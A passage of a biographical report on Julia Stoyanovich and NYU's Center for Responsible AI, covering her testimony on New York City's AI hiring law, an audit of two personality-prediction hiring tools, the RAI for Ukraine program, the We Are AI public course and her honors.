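Stoyanovich founded the Center for Responsible AI in 2020 with Steven Kuyan, who ran entrepreneurship programs at Tandon. Kuyan was also co-founder and managing director of the school's Future Labs, which support technology start-ups. More than 145 companies had by then completed the labs' programs. The notes to *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast with both founders, describe the center as a laboratory for applied research and building tools, whose work grows out of "real world collaborations". That plan suits the pair, since Kuyan worked with companies and Stoyanovich with researchers and government.

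The center's stated goal was a future in which society accepts only responsible AI. According to NYU Tandon's *Center for Responsible AI*, its more practical aim was to bring together work already going on around New York.

Accounts of who founded the center differ. In November 2020 Stoyanovich told the City Council that she was the founding director "together with my colleague Steven Kuyan". The podcast notes, from when she was still an assistant professor, call them both "Co-Founder & Director". But the "About the Founder" section of the center's *Center for Responsible AI Brochure*, from some years later, covers only Stoyanovich. A later speaker biography still calls her "Co-Founder and Director". The early accounts are better evidence, especially as one is her own, so Kuyan should count as a co-founder. The brochure may just reflect who leads the center now.

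### The hiring bill

The center's first policy case was a bill on hiring software. Employers use this software to target job advertisements, screen résumés and assess interviews, and the Council was considering whether to require bias audits. Stoyanovich spoke in strong support of the bill on November 12, 2020, but warned that without much more work the audits could become "a rubber stamp". She credited three NSF awards (1926250, 1934464 and 1922658) with funding her research in this area.

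In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020), she drew evidence from several stages of hiring. In one experiment, researchers created web users who were identical except for their stated gender. Google showed ads for a coaching service for high-paying executive jobs 1,852 times to the male users and 318 times to the female users. Amazon built a résumé screener to increase the diversity of its workforce, but the tool learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's". Stoyanovich stressed that Amazon could not fix this by technical means alone, despite its almost unlimited data and computing power.

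Her first recommendation was to widen the audits. The usual test for bias, disparate impact, compares how often different groups get a good outcome. She wanted auditors to report also on whether the traits a tool uses are relevant to the job, since software can pick up patterns that are accidental or reflect past bias. She also wanted them to report whether the tool works at all, because a tool that chose people at random would treat every group alike and still be useless. She thought some products were close to that, and called software that predicts job performance from body language in a video "an elaborate random number generator" at best. Because a tool that works for one population may fail for another, she wanted auditors to say whether the people a vendor tested its tool on resemble New Yorkers. She also asked for one public set of criteria, so that employers could compare products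 and residents could comment on the standards.

She also recommended telling applicants which qualifications or characteristics the tool had used to screen them, because people can correct or contest only what they know about. She proposed a version of her nutritional label that applicants could compare across jobs and vendors. They should also be able to act on it. For example, an applicant who learned that a certificate would have helped could take the exam before applying again.

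Her last recommendation was that the city fund public education about data and algorithms, with hiring as the example. Disclosure does little for people who cannot interpret it, and they cannot help set standards for audits they do not understand. She told the Council that the task force had recommended public education a year earlier, but "we have not yet seen the City act". Officials said the pandemic had slowed their work with the public. Stoyanovich answered that the pandemic did not have to slow it, because the center was already doing such work with Queens Public Library.

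The sessions, called "Uncovering Hidden Decisions: AI in Hiring", introduced people to data, algorithms and AI and gave job seekers practical advice. The organizers also explained the bill and asked participants what they thought of its rules on audits and disclosure. She said there was substantial public interest, though she gave no attendance figures. She testified five days before the last session. In May 2021 the center and the library followed the series with a public course, We Are AI.

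Several civil rights groups shared her worries about the bill but did not support it. The NYCLU (2020), New York's civil liberties union, opposed it as drafted because it would "give cover to vendors" of discriminatory tools and offer applicants very little protection. The AI Now Institute, the Legal Aid Society and others said in a joint letter, published by the civic technology group BetaNYC (2020), that they could not support it in its current form. Stoyanovich wanted the Council to pass the bill and to make the audits and disclosures meaningful, and she offered the center's help with both.

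The Council passed the bill in November 2021, and it became Local Law 144. Stoyanovich called it a "big deal" in Fortune's *A.I. hiring software faces a regulatory reckoning* (2021). According to NYU Tandon's *Julia Stoyanovich comments on NYC bill to rein in AI hiring tools*, she had given input while the Council was drafting it and thought its disclosure rules were the best part.

The law required less than she had asked for. Employers must have a tool audited for bias every year and tell applicants that they are using it, but the audit covers race and gender, not job relevance or effectiveness. Standard labels were still a proposal in January 2023, when Stoyanovich (2023) commented on the city's draft rules for the law. She recommended showing applicants one label before the screening and another after the decision, and involving job seekers directly in designing and testing the labels.

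Press reports at the time of the vote suggested that a tool would have to pass its audit. For example, The Star's *New York City aims to be first to rein in AI hiring tools* (2021) reported that employers could not use a tool unless the audit showed it would not discriminate. In a later summary of the law, the City of New York (2025) listed as a limitation that companies do not have to act when an audit finds bias. It also reported that in 2024 some employers had not published their audits and some had not given applicants the required notice.

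## What has she done as the center's director, with whom, and with what recognition?

Since the center opened in 2020, Stoyanovich has led its work in research, education and AI policy, the three areas listed in its brochure. Her regular co-authors have included the NYU doctoral students Andrew Bell, Lucius Bynum, Falaah Arif Khan and Lucas Rosenblatt, several of whom also worked on the center's courses.

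### An audit of personality tests

In testimony in November 2020, Stoyanovich asked the City Council to make auditors report whether a hiring tool works at all. Eleven days later, she and her colleagues began their own test of whether such tools work. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) examined Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict an applicant's personality from the text of a résumé or LinkedIn profile. Employers can use either to rank applicants by how closely they match an ideal candidate.

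The team included center researcher Mona Sloane, Paul Squires of NYU's psychology department, and Hilke Schellmann of its journalism institute. Schellmann had earlier tested automated phone interview software and found that it gave "English competency" scores to a candidate who spoke only German or Chinese.

Neither company published its training data or explained how it had measured accuracy, so the team could study only the products' inputs and outputs. They tested assumptions built into the products, using an approach that Sloane had helped develop. For example, an employer can rank one person's résumé against another person's LinkedIn profile, which makes sense only if the two sources give comparable scores. Two other assumptions were that the file format doesn't affect the score and that the same document will get the same score a month later.

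Ninety-four NYU graduate students in technical fields took part, and most supplied both a résumé and a LinkedIn address. The team paid about $3,000 for subscriptions and ran the documents through the products between November 2020 and September 2021, changing one feature at a time where possible. Both products score four traits from a test called DiSC: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Humantic AI also scores the "Big Five" traits, which psychologists have studied far more. The DiSC website advises against using the test to screen job applicants.

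The team used rank correlation to compare two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means both sets put everyone in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. With five applicants, swapping the last two gives a correlation of 0.9. If the people in places 1 to 5 on the first list come 3rd, 1st, 5th, 2nd and 4th on the second, the correlation is 0.3. The team took its pass mark of 0.90 from a standard work on psychological testing, which calls that the "bare minimum" for decisions about individuals.

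| What changed | Crystal, lowest to highest trait | Humantic AI, lowest to highest trait |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the same résumé | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.233 to 0.526 | −0.310 to 0.297 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| Same résumé, scored a month later | No change | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn profile, seven to ten months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

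The Humantic AI figures in the second row cover only the 27 people whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn. The first row compares PDF with plain text for Crystal but PDF with Word for Humantic AI, so it does not show that Humantic AI handles formats better.

Two people's steadiness scores in Crystal rose from about 30 to about 60 when their résumés were PDFs instead of plain text, and two others' scores roughly halved.

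Humantic AI also had a privacy problem. If a document contained both an email address and a LinkedIn link, the system permanently connected the two. The researchers, using their own accounts, could then submit a page containing only the email address and get back the personality profile based on LinkedIn. They could also change the score for a LinkedIn profile by submitting a linked résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". The company's opt-out form did not seem to work.

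Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. The file format result supports this most directly, because if Crystal gives one person two very different steadiness scores for the same text, at least one of them is wrong. The results for LinkedIn profiles months apart are weaker evidence, since people update their profiles. Résumés and LinkedIn profiles also contain different text, but if an employer ranks people using a mix of the two, the ranking still depends heavily on which one each person sent.

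Checking a test's stability can show that it fails but not that it works, since a program that scored applicants by the number of letters in their surname would be perfectly stable and useless. The audit also did not examine whether the products discriminated or changed who got hired. Its small sample consisted entirely of technical students at one university. Humantic AI discovered the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The team declined in order to stay independent, and could not rule out that the company then changed its system.

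These results describe the two products as they were in 2020 and 2021. The team released its auditing software for others to use. The yearly bias audits under New York's hiring law would not catch such faults.

Sloane, Stoyanovich and three others next studied recruiters who search for candidates with LinkedIn Recruiter. In their 2023 paper, which her NYU Tandon profile summarizes, they reported that recruiters did not trust the ranked results blindly and often went back to adjust their keywords. The team proposed adding a nutritional label to the results. One part would explain how the system works in general, and another the particular search, so a recruiter could see what to change. They left testing the label with recruiters for future work.

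### Other research

Much of the center's other research concerns harm that enters a system through its data. Stoyanovich, Arif Khan and two colleagues reported one such finding in a 2023 paper, "Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making". The bibliography dblp lists her work with Rosenblatt on differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding random noise to results, and with Bynum and Joshua Loftus on "what if" reasoning about fairness and ways to reduce inequality.

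In 2025 she and four co-authors published ShaRP, a method for explaining rankings with Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among the factors behind it. Her papers on language models that year dealt with safeguards that trade some performance for safety, and with what people think of chatbots as classroom tutors.

With George Fletcher, a database researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, she has also studied what data systems leave out. Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory Undone* that deleting a person's record from a database does not remove its influence on a language model already trained on it. They argue that removing that influence, which is called unlearning, can protect privacy or get rid of propaganda, but could also silence people whose views are already scarce in the data. The paper is a proposal for a talk and does not offer a method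 for telling good uses from bad ones.

### Research with students in Ukraine

*Memory Undone* has four authors, two of whom work at Ukrainian Catholic University (UCU) in Lviv, the center's partner in the RAI for Ukraine program. Stoyanovich started the program with Yaroslav Prytula, UCU's dean of applied sciences, four months after Russia's invasion in February 2022. She said its short-term goal was to help students continue their studies and its long-term goal was to help Ukraine rebuild (NYU Tandon, 2022). More than 70 students also took free online summer classes at NYU that year.

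The research program is entirely remote. It takes undergraduate and graduate students who live in Ukraine and study computer science or a related subject there. They receive stipends and academic credit. According to a 2023 call for applications on the Sumy State University Library website, they would also receive visiting student status at NYU, and master's students would be preferred.

In the first summer, 18 students worked in eight teams, each with two mentors, on projects planned to last six weeks, according to Matthews (2023) in the engineering education magazine *Prism*. The work continued into 2023. In fall 2023, 34 students worked on 16 projects over three months, according to NYU Courant Institute's *Fall 2023 Responsible AI Research Program Showcase* (2023).

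Mentors propose the topics. In 2023, according to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, about 20 students who liked one group's topic introduced themselves for five minutes each. The mentors took on four and met with them online every week. One of the mentors was Michael Benedikt of Oxford, who had worked with Stoyanovich on the 2008 paper about searching tagged web pages.

By July 2025 the program had supported more than 70 students from 12 Ukrainian universities, according to UkraiNet's *Responsible AI for Ukraine* (2025). They had worked with 48 mentors on more than 40 projects, which led to 17 peer-reviewed papers. NYU Tandon's *From Brooklyn to the United Nations* (2026) reports a larger network of more than 70 mentors at 35 institutions in 12 countries.

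One of the first projects examined how much a well-known result about fairness matters in practice. The result is that when an outcome is more common in one group than another, an imperfect prediction cannot exactly satisfy several common fairness measures at once. Tetiana Zakharchenko (then Herasymova) and Nazarii Drushchak, two of the Ukrainian participants, worked on the project with Bell. Using five real datasets, they found that small adjustments could reduce bias on several measures with little loss of accuracy, as Matthews reported. This is consistent with the mathematical result, which rules out only exact equality. Bynum, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich were also co-authors.

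Zakharchenko's career illustrates the program's purpose. She had a doctorate in mathematics and joined while retraining in data analysis. By 2023 she was an assistant professor at UCU and helped coordinate the program. She now directs UCU's computer science program.

### Counting displaced school leavers

Zakharchenko, Drushchak, Bell and Arif Khan also worked with Stoyanovich and Oleksandra Konopatska on a study of how the invasion affected Ukrainian students finishing high school. The NYU VIDA Center, a data research center where Stoyanovich is a member, announced the results on July 25, 2025. The study appeared in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, a separate journal with the same publisher as *Nature*, although NYU has called it "a Nature study".

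The team used eight years of records, covering about 1.5 million students, from Ukraine's university entrance exam, which is similar to the American SAT. Each record showed where a student was officially registered and where the student took the exam, so a mismatch in 2022 suggested that the student had moved. Many towns and districts had changed names or boundaries since 2016. To avoid mistaking a town's new name for a student's move, the team first gave every place and school a permanent identifier.

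The NYU release, which appears on NYU Tandon's *Andrew Bell* page, gives two main estimates for 2022:

- About 36,500 students, or 16 percent of the graduating class, took the exam away from home because of the war. Of these, 64 percent were abroad, mostly in Poland and Germany, and the rest were elsewhere in Ukraine.
- About 41,500 fewer students took the exam than in 2021, a fall of 21 percent.

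Together they make up the total of at least 78,000 students, or 34 percent of the class. Ukraine had moved the exam from paper to computer and offered it in 32 countries, which made it possible to see where many of the students abroad had gone.

NYU's percentages imply that about 156,000 people took the exam in 2022, so by the first estimate of 36,500, nearly a quarter of them were displaced. The estimate leaves out students who fled and skipped the exam, so it is probably too low as a count of everyone who moved. But registrations can be out of date, and some students registered in Donetsk and Luhansk, where fighting began in 2014, may have moved years before the invasion.

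The second estimate is the difference between two yearly totals, so it doesn't show that the war caused these students "to abandon the traditional pathway to higher education entirely", as the release says. Some may have taken the exam a year later or applied to universities abroad, and the number of graduates may have changed between the two years.

Displacement and missed exams affected different groups. Among the displaced students, 84 percent came from urban areas, although rural students made up 31 percent of all exam takers. The number of exam takers fell most among rural young men. Stoyanovich said it fell more for them than for rural students or male students as a whole, and called this "an intersectional disadvantage". The same pattern would appear if living in a rural area and being male each had a separate effect and the two added up, so it does not by itself show that the combination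 added a further disadvantage.

### We Are AI

The center developed We Are AI, its main course for the public, with Queens Public Library and the education nonprofit P2PU. As Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues (2025) describe in *We Are AI*, participants meet for five 90-minute sessions in a "learning circle", a small group that studies together without a teacher. One or two facilitators, who don't need to be experts, keep the discussion going. Most sessions have a video of about ten minutes, followed by exercises and discussion. The course has no homework and requires no mathematics or programming.

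In the first session, everyone writes a recipe for chicken noodle soup, which is a kind of algorithm. The group then discusses whose recipe is best, which depends on whether a chef, a parent or a school cafeteria is choosing. The second session covers how computers learn from data. One example is credit card fraud, where someone has to decide whether it is worse to block a real purchase or let a theft through. The third session is about the ethics of self-driving cars. In the fourth, participants try out a deliberately discriminatory hiring system at a made-up company, and in the last they discuss software that rates the risk of child neglect.

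A comic book accompanies each session, and the series is available in English, Spanish and Ukrainian. Stoyanovich also co-wrote an earlier comic series, *Data, Responsibly*, for readers interested in data science.

The evaluation covered two groups in 2023, with 15 librarians and other staff at NYU in New York and 26 at NYU Abu Dhabi. Two librarians from the first group led the second. Participants rated their own understanding out of 10 before and after the course.

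| Group | Participants | Completed both surveys | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, summer 2023 | 15 | 12 | 4.08 | 6.33 |
| Abu Dhabi, fall 2023 | 26 | 18 | 4.19 | 5.89 |

All respondents reported at least a moderate improvement, but most still described their understanding of algorithms as "fuzzy" or "moderate". They rated their own confidence and did not take a test. Stoyanovich and colleagues report completion rates of 92.3 and 85.7 percent, but those exclude people who never filled in the first survey. Of everyone who took the course, 80 percent in New York and 69 percent in Abu Dhabi completed both surveys. All the participants were volunteers who worked at a university, so the results are weak evidence of how the course would work for the general public.

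The second group is better evidence that the format can spread, because its facilitators had been learners a few months earlier. Participants criticized the course for not covering generative AI and for using some examples that made little sense outside the United States, and they wanted more concrete suggestions for what to do next. The team planned new material on chatbots and a module on how citizens can get involved.

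Stoyanovich and Ludovic Righetti, who directs NYU's Center for Robotics and Embodied Intelligence, also lead a three-year NSF project to make courses on responsible AI and robotics required for graduate students in those fields. They will add the subject to existing technical courses and train teachers at partner institutions, including UCU and the Technical University of Munich. Righetti said in an NYU Tandon announcement that most robotics technology can be repurposed for military use, but that most universities don't teach students about this risk. According to a copy of the NSF record, the grant runs from September 2025 to August 2028.

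### At the United Nations

Stoyanovich and Righetti also advise the UN's disarmament office and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on a project about the misuse of civilian AI. In 2025, their two centers co-hosted a three-day event for the project at NYU and UN headquarters.

She spoke at UN headquarters twice in February 2026. At a panel on young people and AI, she told a story from a children's book she had co-written, about a boy who lets an AI take over his mother's birthday celebration. He later learns to work with the AI while still doing part of the job himself. She used the story to argue that the pleasure of making or learning something depends on effort.

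Her other talk was for senior officials from national statistics agencies, which publish figures such as gross domestic product. For years these agencies have tried to make their data open and easy to reuse. Stoyanovich argued that this is no longer enough, because AI systems now collect official figures and repeat them without the information people need to interpret them.

Suppose an agency first estimates that the economy grew by 0.4 percent and later revises this to 0.1 percent. An AI system that collected the first estimate may keep repeating it, or combine it with revised figures for other periods. The person who asked sees a confident answer with no date, margin of error or sign of a revision. Stoyanovich gave a similar example about GDP trends and warned that such errors will matter more as AI systems themselves act on the figures.

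She proposed that agencies attach machine-readable nutritional labels to their data. Each label would give a figure's source, date, uncertainty and conditions of use. She also wanted agencies to have a way to detect and correct misuse of their data by AI systems.

A label would help developers who want to handle official data properly, and it would make careless use easier to detect. But an agency can't force someone else's AI system to read the label or show it to users. Stoyanovich acknowledged that agencies don't control these systems, and said that chief statisticians should see themselves as stewards of public knowledge as well as suppliers of data.

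### Funders and honors

NSF has remained an important funder. Three of its awards supported We Are AI, and one of them had also funded her research on hiring. The Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, paid for part of the Ukraine study. The center's brochure also lists Meta and Pivotal Ventures, Melinda French Gates's company, among the funders of her research.

| Date | Honor | What it recognizes |
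|---|---|---|
| By June 2024 | Senior member of the ACM | Professional experience and achievement in computing |
| June 2024 | Fellow of BIFOLD, an AI and data research institute in Berlin | A research affiliation, with plans to collaborate on responsible data engineering |
| January 2025 | Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers | Exceptional potential for leadership early in a research career |
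| 2026 | Above & Beyond Award from *City & State*, a New York politics magazine | Contributions to New York through policy work and public education |

Before her BIFOLD fellowship, Stoyanovich had worked with BIFOLD researcher Sebastian Schelter on mlinspect. BIFOLD's *Welcome Julia Stoyanovich* (2024) also mentions her long-standing friendship with Schelter and his BIFOLD colleague Volker Markl.

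The presidential award is the US government's highest honor for early-career scientists and engineers. Nearly 400 people received it in the same round, according to Campbell (2025), writing for ADM+S, an Australian research center where Stoyanovich is a partner investigator. NSF recommended her. In the official citation, NSF praises "groundbreaking research at the frontiers of science and technology" but does not mention AI, data or fairness.
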